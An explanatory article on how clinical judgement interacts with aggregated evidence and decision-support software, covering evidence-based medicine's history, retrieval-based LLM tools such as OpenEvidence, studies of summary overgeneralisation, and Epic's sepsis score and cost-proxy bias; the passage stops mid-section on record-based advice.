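# Clinical judgement and algorithmic decision-making in medicine: reliance on aggregated evidence and health-system data

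## What is the worry about clinical judgement and aggregated evidence?

Clinicians exercise clinical judgement when they weigh findings, evidence, their own experience and the patient's wishes to reach a decision about one patient. Aggregated evidence is knowledge drawn from many patients, through published studies or pooled health records. Medicine has long needed both, since even a textbook summarises cases its reader never saw. Over the past three decades, though, aggregated evidence has gained authority relative to personal experience, and software now turns it into advice about individual patients, often within seconds. Some doctors and ethicists worry that this advice is replacing clinical judgement when it should inform it.

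Clinical judgement and aggregated evidence can disagree even in an ordinary visit, as in this invented example. A 74-year-old woman comes to her family doctor for a blood pressure check. The reading is high, her record lists two blood pressure drugs, and the practice's software recommends adding a third. That is reasonable advice for a patient whose pressure stays high on two drugs. But the doctor saw her grip the desk as she stood up, and suspects that more medicine would do harm. When the doctor asks, she says she stopped one of the tablets a month ago because it made her dizzy. None of this was in the record. Štajduhar (2026), in *Where do large language models belong in clinical work?*, describes such gaps, including a symptom that nobody mentioned or a medicine that the patient stopped taking without anyone recording it.

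The example favours the doctor's judgement. Suppose instead that the patient takes both tablets faithfully, that she gripped the desk because of a stiff knee, and that the doctor is thinking of another patient who fell last month. The same hunch then leaves the patient with untreated high blood pressure and a greater risk of stroke. The doctor may feel equally sure in both cases, so anecdotes on either side do little to settle the question.

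### What the tools do, and what judgement includes

Accounts of clinical judgement differ in scope. *Clinical judgement & evidence-based medicine* treats it as the sum of all the cognitive processes in a clinical decision, which includes more than diagnosis. Chida (2026) gives an example in *The Most Important Thing AI Can’t Do in Medicine*. As a medical student, she questioned a woman with abdominal pain and constipation and concluded that she had irritable bowel syndrome. Her supervisor asked the same questions, noticed that the woman was looking at the ground, and asked what was worrying her. The woman's sister had just been diagnosed with stage 4 colon cancer. The supervisor still thought irritable bowel syndrome was the most likely explanation, so a test of diagnostic accuracy would have scored him and his student the same. But he had also found out what the patient was afraid of, and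 they spent the rest of the visit discussing that fear and her future cancer screening.

Decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific alerts, risk scores, answers or recommendations. Older forms do one narrow job, such as warning that two drugs interact. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that answers questions in prose, has no fixed task. During training, it repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers to improve the predictions. *Artificial Authority* describes the result as a system that has learned statistical patterns from very large collections of text and estimates which words are likely to follow a prompt. Further training steers it towards useful answers. A doctor can therefore type in a patient's age, laboratory values and drugs, ask what to do, and get a written recommendation.

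Some of these systems retrieve documents and then write an answer that cites them. One of them, OpenEvidence, had 703,265 monthly active users among US clinicians in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Clinicians in the focus groups of *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* said they consulted it as they would an informed colleague. Other systems interact with the patient before the doctor does. BMJ's *Don’t let AI steal your first thought* (2026) describes a primary care programme at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital system, in which an AI agent takes the history, drafts possible diagnoses and treatments, and sends the physician a summary.

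### From Feinstein to evidence-based medicine

The argument over how doctors should reason is much older than these tools. In *Clinical Judgment* (1967), the American physician Alvan Feinstein, who had studied mathematics before medicine, objected that laboratory scientists had to specify their methods and data so that others could reproduce their work, while doctors could defend a treatment with a hunch or with undefined "experience". According to *La ciencia del juicio clínico de Alvan Feinstein* (Estrada-Mesa and Higuita-Gutiérrez, 2024), he proposed treating the care of each patient as an experiment and judgement as an "intellectual technology", with its own methods for gathering evidence and organising thought. He wanted clinicians to agree on definitions of signs and symptoms and to let colleagues cross-check their findings. He did not want machines to take over the job, because he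 thought that much of what matters in a sick person can be detected only by a human observer.

Feinstein's ideas spread through McMaster University in Hamilton, Ontario, which founded its medical school in 1968. Zimerman (2013), in *Evidence-Based Medicine*, recounts that Feinstein proposed its department of clinical epidemiology and biostatistics, the first in the world, and spent two years there as a visiting professor. David Sackett directed the department and from 1978 taught short courses in "critical appraisal", meaning how to read a study and decide whether to trust it. Around 1990 his colleague Gordon Guyatt organised a residency programme around these methods and called it evidence-based medicine. The name soon stood for a movement to base care on systematically appraised research.

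The Evidence-Based Medicine Working Group announced the movement in November 1992 with *Evidence-Based Medicine*, an article in the American journal JAMA. It declared a new paradigm that "de-emphasizes intuition, unsystematic clinical experience, and pathophysiologic rationale" as sufficient grounds for a decision. Pathophysiologic rationale is reasoning from how a disease works in the body. The article opens with a man of 43 who has just had his first seizure and wants to know whether he will have another. In the old way, a senior doctor tells the resident, a doctor in specialist training, that the risk is high, she passes this on, and the patient leaves in "vague trepidation". In the new way, she searches a database, finds 25 articles, picks the one directly relevant to her question, checks its methods against rules she has learned, and decides that its results apply to him. The search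 costs $2.68 and takes half an hour. She can then tell him that his risk of another seizure is 43% to 51% within one year and 51% to 60% within three, and that it would probably fall below 20% after 18 months without a seizure.

The group expected readers to take this as an attack on experience, and responded in the same article that clinical instincts are a necessary part of competence and that many aspects of practice will never be adequately tested. It objected instead to reliance on authority, arguing that a doctor who could appraise evidence need not take a senior colleague's word. The group also acknowledged that it had no proof that patients whose doctors worked this way had better health, and it did not expect anyone to run the long trials that could provide it.

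Doctors still objected, and *Expertise in evidence-based medicine* interprets the movement's best-known definition as partly a response to them. In *Evidence based medicine*, Sackett, Rosenberg and colleagues (1996) defined it as the "conscientious, explicit, and judicious use of current best evidence" in decisions about the care of individual patients. Practising it meant integrating that evidence with individual clinical expertise. They described this expertise as the proficiency and judgement that clinicians acquire through practice, which includes taking thoughtful account of a patient's predicament, rights and preferences. They thought doctors needed both, because practice risked becoming "tyrannised by evidence" that did not suit the patient if doctors lacked expertise, and would fall out of date if they lacked evidence. Keeping up with general medicine would have meant examining 19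 articles a day, every day of the year, but British consultants reported reading for well under an hour a week.

Under this definition, clinicians use their expertise to decide whether a finding applies to a patient. This strongly protects their judgement in principle, but the definition includes no test of whether they have used that power well. It did not satisfy Feinstein himself, who became a critic of the McMaster programme, or others, who objected that average results may not hold for an individual patient.

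The definition also assumed that the doctor handles the evidence. The resident in the seizure case searched for the evidence, appraised it and applied it herself. In *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, Bihorac (2026), a physician who teaches AI in medicine, argues that this is what has changed, because pocket guides and online references left retrieval and synthesis to the doctor, whereas the new tool is "a confident oracle". That description is slightly overstated for tools that cite their sources, since a doctor can still open the paper, though nothing in the workflow requires it.

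### The collective medical mind

*Implementing Machine Learning in Health Care*, a short commentary by Char, Shah and Magnus in the New England Journal of Medicine (2018), sets out the modern form of the worry. They argue that as medicine moves to shift work, fewer clinicians follow a disease from its first signs to its final outcome, so fewer build up experience of how cases turn out. Machine learning, meaning software that finds patterns in data, can fill the gap. They saw the "collective medical mind" coming to consist of journal articles and health-system records instead of individual clinicians' experience. The prospect of learning from so many patients excited them, but they feared that this electronic memory "may take on an authority that was perhaps never intended", as clinicians turn to it for the diagnosis itself and no longer just for support.

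Such authority is more troubling because the memory records what doctors chose to do as well as the course of disease. Char and colleagues use the example of extremely premature infants. If clinicians always withdraw care from them, a system trained on the records may predict that the condition is always fatal. Doctors who trust the prediction will withdraw care again, so the data will contain no survivors to show that it is wrong. Char and colleagues add that writing a disputed practice into an algorithm can give it a legitimacy that the data do not support. Their commentary was a forecast, written before LLMs reached the clinic, and it does not measure how far the shift had gone.

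Eight years later, Aird (2026), in *When Execution Replaces Judgment*, described the shift as something he sees at work. Residents sit at computers, enter a suspected diagnosis, pull up a pathway and place orders, sometimes before anyone has seen the patient. He writes, "Execution remains. Judgment thins." Aird accepts that evidence-based medicine has saved lives and reduced harmful variation, but he objects that guidelines assume someone has already worked out what kind of problem the patient has, and that hospital systems reward speed and compliance without checking that anyone has done so. The essay is personal testimony without quantitative data, and much of what he describes (order sets, protocols, compliance boxes) doesn't require AI. However, most participants in the small interview study *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* did not fear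 losing their clinical autonomy, though loss of skill and cost pressure came up as risks.

### Four claims that evidence can test

The worry about "eroding judgement" combines four claims: that a tool's advice may not fit the patient, that clinicians follow it when it is wrong, that their unaided skill declines, and that authority passes to those who build, buy or pay for the tools. Each could be true or false independently of the others. For example, a tool might give poor advice that everyone ignores, or excellent advice that still leaves its users less able to work without it.

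The oldest complaint is that aggregated evidence fits some patients badly. Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, two physicians quoted in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), argue that guidelines and trials "skew toward the populations studied" and that real patients often fall outside them because of other illnesses, social circumstances or different goals. Researchers can look for this by checking whether a treatment's effect varies between kinds of patient, or whether a risk score stays accurate in a population other than the one used to develop it. Even if advice does fit some patients badly, the clinician must be able to tell which ones, so the decisive test is to compare the outcomes of following the recommendation with those of departing from it in similar patients. This comparison can still miss outcomes that matter to the patient.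 If the woman with high blood pressure would rather accept a somewhat higher risk of stroke than live with dizziness, a study that counts only strokes will classify her doctor's good decision as a mistake.

Whether clinicians follow wrong advice is easier to study, because an experimenter can plant the error. Bihorac describes a trial in Lahore in which 44 physicians each worked through six written cases. Half received accurate AI suggestions throughout, while the others received three suggestions with deliberate mistakes. Vignette studies like this one involve no real patients, so doctors may take more or less care than they would on a busy ward. Records of real decisions avoid that problem, but if the advice was mostly right, a high acceptance rate doesn't show whether clinicians follow wrong advice. A more useful measure is appropriate reliance, meaning that a clinician takes advice when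 it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Measuring it requires an independent standard of correctness and, ideally, the clinician's answer before seeing the tool's. Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking or to miss what the system did not flag, is a failure of appropriate reliance.

Testing whether clinicians lose skill requires measuring their performance without the tool. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) proposes testing residents on the same problems without help at the start and end of their training, tracking how often clinicians check an answer and whether they keep checking as their trust in the tool grows, and looking closely at questions outside a clinician's own specialty, where wrong answers are hardest to spot. A comparison group that never had the tool is needed because performance also changes with age, workload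 and practice. Deskilling is the loss through disuse of an ability a clinician once had, whereas never-skilling is a trainee's failure to acquire it because a tool did the work. Experienced doctors and trainees need separate studies because a before-and-after test cannot show the loss of an ability that a trainee never had. One physician quoted in *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* feared never-skilling among younger colleagues. Feren (2026), in *Actual Intelligence*, cites an American Medical Association survey in which 81% of physicians used AI in their practices and 88% were concerned about the erosion of clinical skills, but a survey of opinion cannot replace a test of skill.

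The claim about authority is more about institutions than about how clinicians think, and most of the evidence for it is in documents. Char and colleagues warned that designers could steer users towards drugs, tests or devices in which they hold a stake, or towards actions that raise a hospital's quality scores without improving care, and that clinicians might never know. KevinMD's *The shift from physician clinical intelligence to AI infrastructure* (2026) adds that most hospitals do not own the systems they depend on and are "tenants with very nice dashboards". Contracts, sponsorship and audits of the recommendations would show whether money shapes the advice. It also matters who can change an alert's threshold, and whether a doctor who decides against a recommendation or dismisses an alert faces extra paperwork, a refused payment or a lawsuit. Sackett and colleagues answered a version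 of this fear in 1996, when critics predicted that purchasers and managers would hijack evidence-based medicine to cut costs. They called that a misuse, and pointed out that giving each patient the most effective treatment might well cost more.

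## How do published studies become an answer on a doctor's screen?

Several groups of people handle a medical finding before it reaches a clinician as advice, and each group shortens it. One example is the treatment of stable angina, which is chest pain that comes on with effort, in a predictable pattern, because a narrowed coronary artery cannot deliver enough blood to the heart muscle. A cardiologist can hold the artery open with a stent, a small mesh tube, or treat the patient with drugs alone. Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic* uses this choice as an example because the accepted answer changed. For years, opening a blocked artery seemed the obvious treatment, until two large trials, COURAGE and ISCHEMIA, tested it.

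### From trial to order set

The COURAGE investigators, who published in 2007, assessed 35,539 patients and enrolled 2,287. Everyone enrolled received drugs, and about half, chosen at random, also had a procedure to open the artery. Over roughly four and a half years, about 19% of each group died or had a heart attack. ISCHEMIA, published in 2020 with 5,179 patients, also found no clear reduction in deaths and heart attacks. Its investigators excluded people who had serious narrowing of the left main artery, a recent heart attack, or unacceptable pain despite full drug treatment. The exclusions were sensible, since few doctors would let chance decide the care of such patients, but the trial gives no direct evidence about them. One-line summaries of the result seldom mention this. They often leave out symptoms too, although ISCHEMIA patients with frequent angina had less of it after a procedure.

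The next step is the systematic review, in which reviewers search for every trial that addresses a question, judge how well each was done and pool the results. They can pool only the results they find. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the published record on 12 antidepressants with the files that manufacturers had sent to the US Food and Drug Administration. The regulator had judged 38 of 74 trials (51%) positive, but 94% of the trials published in journals appeared positive, because most of the unfavourable ones had either stayed unpublished or been reported as positive. A reviewer who read only journals would have overestimated the drugs' benefits even with sound methods.

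A guideline panel then turns reviews into recommendations. Many panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which rates certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and the panel lowers the rating if the trials have flaws, have conflicting results, include too few patients or studied a different kind of patient, or if other trials seem to have gone unpublished. The panel also labels each recommendation strong or conditional. American cardiology societies grade recommendations on their own scale. Their 2023 guideline recommends opening the artery to improve symptoms if angina still limits the patient's life despite drug treatment and the narrowing is suitable for the procedure.

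Hospitals build some of these recommendations into their software. An order set is a prepared list of tests and drugs that a doctor can sign at once, and an alert is a rule that displays a message when data in the record meet some condition. Both work on coded data. The record will contain a code for angina and a list of prescriptions, but whether the pain stops a patient from walking to the shops is usually in a free-text note, if it was recorded at all. The programmer therefore has to use something the computer can check instead, such as prescriptions for two angina drugs. Such a rule is either triggered or not, regardless of the recommendation's certainty grade, so advice based on weak evidence can look exactly like advice based on strong evidence. Risk scores built from patient records reach the screen by another route and have their own faults.

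### How a retrieval-based tool builds an answer

A retrieval-based tool such as OpenEvidence does not need the hospital's programmer. It uses a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A doctor types in a question, such as whether a 68-year-old man with stable angina should have a stent. The software converts the question into a long list of numbers, as it has already done for every passage in its library, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then scores each passage against the question, often by cosine similarity, cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|), where q is the question's list and p is the passage's. A score closer to 1 means a closer match. The software sends the top-ranked passages and the question to the LLM, which drafts an answer with references.

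The score measures whether a passage is about the same thing as the question. As an essay in Sensible Medicine points out, it does not measure whether the study was good, recent or contradicted by a later trial. In the years just after COURAGE, papers in favour of stenting still outnumbered papers against it, so a tool that ranked by similarity would have retrieved mostly papers on the side the trial had contradicted. The essay cites an estimate that roughly 13% of the articles on medical practice in one year of the New England Journal of Medicine overturned an accepted practice. Ranking by similarity therefore has a weakness, though for any one question it should shrink as reviews and guidelines incorporate the new result.

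*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) examined each step separately. The researchers took 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and broke the expert answers into 1,924 facts that adequate replies had to contain. Two models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, answered every question with and without retrieval. Eighteen medical experts then judged the passages, the citations and the answers.

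The search step failed most often. Only 21.8% of the 16 top-ranked passages contained any of the necessary facts, and for 31% of the questions none of the 16 did. When one patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and the smaller model used them in its reply. Retrieving more passages helped slowly and brought in more irrelevant text. The models also selected passages poorly. Fewer than half of the retrieved passages they cited were relevant, and GPT-4o cited only about half of the relevant passages retrieved. Some references came from none of the retrieved passages. When the team checked such references by hand, it could not verify the existence of 13% of those from GPT-4o and 77% of those from the smaller model.

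Retrieval made the answers slightly worse overall. The experts' factuality score for GPT-4o's responses fell from 68% to 62%. When the search missed a necessary fact, the models tended to leave it out even if they had included it without retrieval, and readers can't easily notice an omission in a fluent answer. GPT-4o also stated that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study that had used that dose to investigate something else. The study was real and on topic but did not support the claim. According to EMARKETER, OpenEvidence says its tool does not hallucinate and won't answer without concrete evidence, but a tool could meet both conditions and still misreport a real paper.

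Kim and colleagues then tried to improve retrieval by having the model reason about the case before rewriting the search query, and by training a filter to discard irrelevant passages. With both changes, retrieval beat the ordinary version for all nine models they tested, but for the two strongest, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, it was no better than answering without retrieval. Rewriting the query could also misdirect the search. In one child's case, the model's initial diagnosis was parvovirus, so it searched for that and never retrieved the evidence for the correct diagnosis, the tick-borne infection ehrlichiosis. The strongest models probably already contain most of the knowledge that public test questions require. Retrieval should matter more for last month's guideline or a hospital's own protocol, which such tests rarely cover.

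All of this concerns a research system, and commercial tools may do better. One reader put the Sensible Medicine essay to OpenEvidence and got the reply that its retrieval gives weight to study design, source and date, and that it points out disagreements in the literature. That may be accurate, but a language model's description of how it was built is generated text like any other, and an outside test of the search step would be much better evidence.

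### How findings grow in the retelling

After a tool finds the right paper, it still has to summarise it. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broadened if the summary dropped a quantity or a limited group ("statins reduce cardiovascular events"), moved a result from the past tense to the present, or turned a description into a recommendation. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Conclusions in the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly in breadth from those in the original abstracts. For 100 medical articles that experts had also summarised for NEJM Journal Watch, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly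 five times as high in the LLM summaries as in the experts' (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion.

Their dulaglutide example shows how a summary can omit important details. A trial had found that the drug, at a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg, controlled blood sugar better than placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. This description leaves out the dose, the duration, the comparison with placebo and the lack of effect on body mass index. It also calls the drug safe, which the trial's stated conclusion did not.

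Some of the overgeneralisations counted are less serious. Changing "did not increase" to "does not increase" is one example, but it would mislead few doctors. Peters and Chin-Yee also did not assess whether other evidence justified the broader claims. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, calls the study careful but advises some scepticism about its conclusions. The headline percentages are best read as the share of summaries that lost some limit on the original claim, which is larger than the share that would lead to a wrong prescription.

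Later studies have used different measures and mostly found similar results. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five newer models to reword single sentences and checked whether the expressed certainty changed. In radiology reports it changed in 24% to 38% of paraphrases, and most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. One report gave chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, and the paraphrase gave it as the cause. Repeated rewording made this worse. Claude 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of medical examples after one rewording and 40% after five. Human raters agreed only weakly about which of two sentences sounded more certain, so the exact figures are uncertain. In *Possible or Definite?* (2026), three LLMs that summarised or revised clinical text turned about two in five of the uncertain statements they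 kept into definite ones.

No setting reliably prevents this. Peters and Chin-Yee recommended a low "temperature", which makes a model's word choice less random, because the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of zero. Belem and colleagues found that models distorted certainty more when they always chose the most likely word. Both results may hold because the studies measured different things, but a developer who lowers the temperature to avoid broad conclusions could make the distortion of certainty worse.

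The tool's answer can also depend on which part of a paper it has. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) tested one LLM on one publisher's journals and found that it often interpreted the main result as stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) found that none of 24 LLMs showed experts' doubt about low-quality findings, even when given the same studies the experts had used for 100 reviews.

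In July 2026 OpenEvidence (2026) announced EvidenceGrade, an attempt to restore the missing grade by displaying the strength of the evidence cited beneath each answer. Pennic (2026), in *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*, reports that the tool adapts GRADE and extends it to the many everyday questions that no panel has appraised. This addresses the right problem, but a GRADE rating is a panel's judgement about a whole body of evidence, and the automatic version is most useful where there is no panel's rating to check it against. Comparing its grades with those of experts on questions they have already graded would show how far to trust it elsewhere.

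### What clinicians ask OpenEvidence

The best data on use come from a study by Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues, published in JAMA on 15 October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic, the platform grew from 355 monthly active users in January 2024 to about 703,000 by June 2026. In all, 952,008 clinicians in the United States, including 556,200 physicians, asked it about 271 million questions. The company says about 650,000 American physicians use the service, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026). The two physician counts may use different definitions of a user, but the platform is an ordinary working tool by either count. *OpenEvidence* (Jeannot, 2026) reports that 90% of users return from one month to the next.

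Harvard Medical School reports that 51.9% of the queries concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment and management, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. The researchers used an LLM to sort the questions, so these shares carry some error. Among physicians, a third of questions were about treatment. Jeannot notes that most research on such tools instead tests diagnosis or exam questions, and concludes that their reliability for choosing a drug or dose remains largely unknown.

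Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of questions fell outside the clinician's own field. The share was highest in emergency medicine, probably mainly because the job is so broad. Still, wrong answers are hardest to spot outside one's own field. Physicians within ten years of graduation used the platform most relative to their numbers, followed by residents and fellows.

Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network licenses content to the platform. There is no particular reason to doubt the counts, which only the company could have supplied. But the study measured use and did not examine whether the answers were right, whether they changed a decision or what happened to the patients.

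### General models against specialised tools

A specialised tool should outperform a general chatbot on medical questions if its value lies in its library. Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, tested this in a study published in Nature Medicine in June 2026. According to Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* (2026), the team compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, the AI version of a long-established medical reference, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They used 500 questions from two public tests, MedQA (licensing-exam questions) and HealthBench (open-ended health conversations). A panel of three AI models assessed the answers.

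The general models scored higher on both. The scores below are from EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*.

| Tool | MedQA | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Best general model | 97.4% (Gemini) | 88.0% (GPT) |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3% |

Peer reviewers objected that the general models had probably been trained on the public questions and their answers. HealthBench is also OpenAI's own test, and OpenAI's model came first on it. In response, the researchers added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Three doctors from a pool of twelve rated each answer without knowing which system had produced it, and the general models did better again. Two outside experts, Adam Rodman and the MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi, found this the most convincing part of the study. It avoids the problem of leaked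 answers, but Ghassemi cautioned that the ratings would favour general models because they write more fluently.

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said the NYU team had asked for access to its software to build a competing tool and had been refused. Oermann replied that the team had disclosed its relevant interests. UpToDate called the sample limited and impossible to reproduce. A later preprint ranked OpenEvidence above the general models, but the company had helped develop and run the data collection and paid the physicians who rated the answers. Neither study settles the ranking, though the June result fits what Kim and colleagues found about retrieval and strong models.

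The products have also changed since then. In September, Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that OpenEvidence's Darwin model had scored 100% on MedQA and that the company was releasing three new models to clinicians. Three months earlier, OpenEvidence had attacked the NYU team for using MedQA. A perfect score shows that exam questions can no longer separate the leading systems, so any comparison has to rely on the open-ended questions, on which OpenEvidence had trailed by 25 points.

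A doctor may use both kinds of system for different tasks. Rodman told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and takes tricky cases to a general model. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician, prefers OpenEvidence's answers and values its references, but said it would be "crazy" to follow every recommendation for every patient.

### What gets into the library, and who pays

A retrieval-based tool passes on the flaws in the papers it retrieves. The clearest precedent is a European cardiology guideline from before LLMs. It recommended starting beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart, before surgery in patients at risk, and relied partly on the Dutch DECREASE trials. In 2011 Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam dismissed the trials' lead investigator for scientific misconduct. When Sonia Bouri and colleagues pooled the nine trials that remained trustworthy, they found that starting the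 drugs raised deaths within 30 days by 27%. Doctors who had followed the guideline were practising evidence-based medicine as intended. Screening out retracted papers would not have protected their patients, because for years nobody had reason to retract the trials.

Publishers decide what else the library contains. OpenEvidence has content agreements with the New England Journal of Medicine and JAMA, according to EMARKETER. Access to full articles is valuable because results can look much stronger in an abstract, but the agreements could also tilt answers towards the journals that signed. They also give the publishers a stake in the tool's success, even though their journals are the best placed to scrutinise it. The Massachusetts Medical Society, which owns the New England Journal, lists OpenEvidence as a backer on its *MMS Corporate Supporter* page.

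Clinicians pay nothing for the core product, which Boing Boing reports is funded by advertising from drug and device companies. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that annualised revenue reached $300 million in July 2026, twice the figure at the end of 2025. IT之家's *又一家AI明星公司诞生* (2026), citing Business Insider, reports that several hospital systems joined the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in a $250 million investment that valued the company at $15 billion. Medical journals have carried drug advertisements for generations, but an advertisement can now reach a doctor at the moment of choosing a treatment for a particular patient. Advertising revenue gives the company a motive to favour advertisers, but does not show that it does so. To test for actual influence, someone outside the company would need to ask the tool the same treatment questions repeatedly and check whether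 advertised drugs appear more often than the guidelines warrant.

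## How do other patients' records become advice about one patient?

Trials exclude many patients whom doctors routinely treat. The ISCHEMIA investigators, for example, excluded people with serious narrowing of the left main coronary artery. Hospital records show which treatment each of these patients received and what happened next. Software can turn such records into advice about a new patient by calculating a risk score, comparing the outcomes of similar past patients, or simulating what may happen to the new patient.

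Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, has tools of all three kinds in use or in development. Its newer tools draw on Cosmos, a database in which its customers pool patient records stripped of names and other identifiers. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026), Cosmos covers over 320 million patients and 23 billion medical encounters. Wachter (2025) observed in *AI for clinical decision support* that this gives Epic data that OpenEvidence lacks on the choices of tens of thousands of clinicians and the later course of their patients' illnesses. Outsiders can't easily check the conclusions Epic draws from these data, because only people at contributing organisations can apply for direct access and, according to Epic's *About Cosmos*, nobody can buy access.

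### Risk scores and the sepsis model

A risk score estimates the chance that a patient will have some outcome, such as a stroke or a return to hospital. The developer takes past patients whose outcomes are known, and a statistical procedure finds the weights that best separate those who had the outcome from those who did not. In logistic regression, a common method, the estimated probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)),

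where each x is a fact from the record and each b is its weight. Suppose b₀ is −4, fever adds 1.2 and a fast pulse adds 1.0. A patient with neither sign then has a risk of 1.8%, and a patient with both has a risk of 14%. The hospital picks a threshold, and the software alerts staff when a patient crosses it.

In 2018 Epic released a score of this type for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the score on 38,455 hospitalisations. They found an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. At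 the threshold the team tested, the score flagged 33% of the patients who had sepsis (its sensitivity), and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis (its positive predictive value). *From Algorithm to Bedside* notes that it still generated alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations.

One likely reason for the gap is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a score that rises after the order can look accurate in old records without adding anything to what the doctor knows. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the probable faults, along with a definition of sepsis that did not match clinical criteria.

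Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients' records. When Wong and Currey's team tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the team's results supported the company's figures. The new version beat the old one at every site, and it still did fairly well when the researchers counted only scores from before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test.

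False alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a score that triggers an alert at one hospital may not trigger one at another. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the first version. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's other scores also performed worse in outside tests than in the company's own, and that their performance varied a lot between hospitals. Even an accurate alert may not improve patients' health, and only studies of their outcomes can show whether it does.

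### Cost as a stand-in for illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a score that, unlike the sepsis score, predicted its outcome well but was built to predict the wrong one. American health systems used this score to choose patients for programmes that gave extra nursing help and appointments to people with complex needs. At the score that automatically qualified a patient, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than White patients.

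The developer had trained the software to predict each patient's costs. Cost is easy to find in the records and usually rises with illness, so it seemed a reasonable substitute for illness. But the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because they had less access to care, and the software reproduced that difference. The usual accuracy test could not reveal the fault because it compared predicted costs with actual costs. Obermeyer's team found it by comparing the scores with laboratory results and diagnoses. They calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who qualified for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

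The developer repeated the analysis on its own national data, found the same bias, and worked with the researchers on a new target that combined cost with health. Changing the target cut the measured bias by 84%, without a better algorithm or a larger database. New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary had sold the software, demanding that it fix the problem or stop using the product. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, calls this type of error "proxy-label misspecification". A sepsis score that learns from billing codes can have the same problem, because the codes depend on what staff documented as well as on who was ill.

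### The green button

A risk score may put a patient's risk of sepsis at 14%, but it doesn't compare treatments. To judge which antibiotic would lower that risk most, the doctor would like to know what happened to similar patients who received each one.

The idea of using other patients' records to advise on one patient is about as old as hospital computers. In 1972 Alvan Feinstein, who had asked doctors to be more exact about their methods in his book *Clinical Judgment*, co-wrote a paper on a conversational computer program for estimating prognosis. In 2011 three Stanford doctors described a girl with lupus, an immune disease, who seemed at risk of dangerous blood clots. They found no good studies of whether to give her a blood thinner, so they searched the hospital's records of other children with lupus. Clots had been more common in children with her complications, so they gave her the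 drug.

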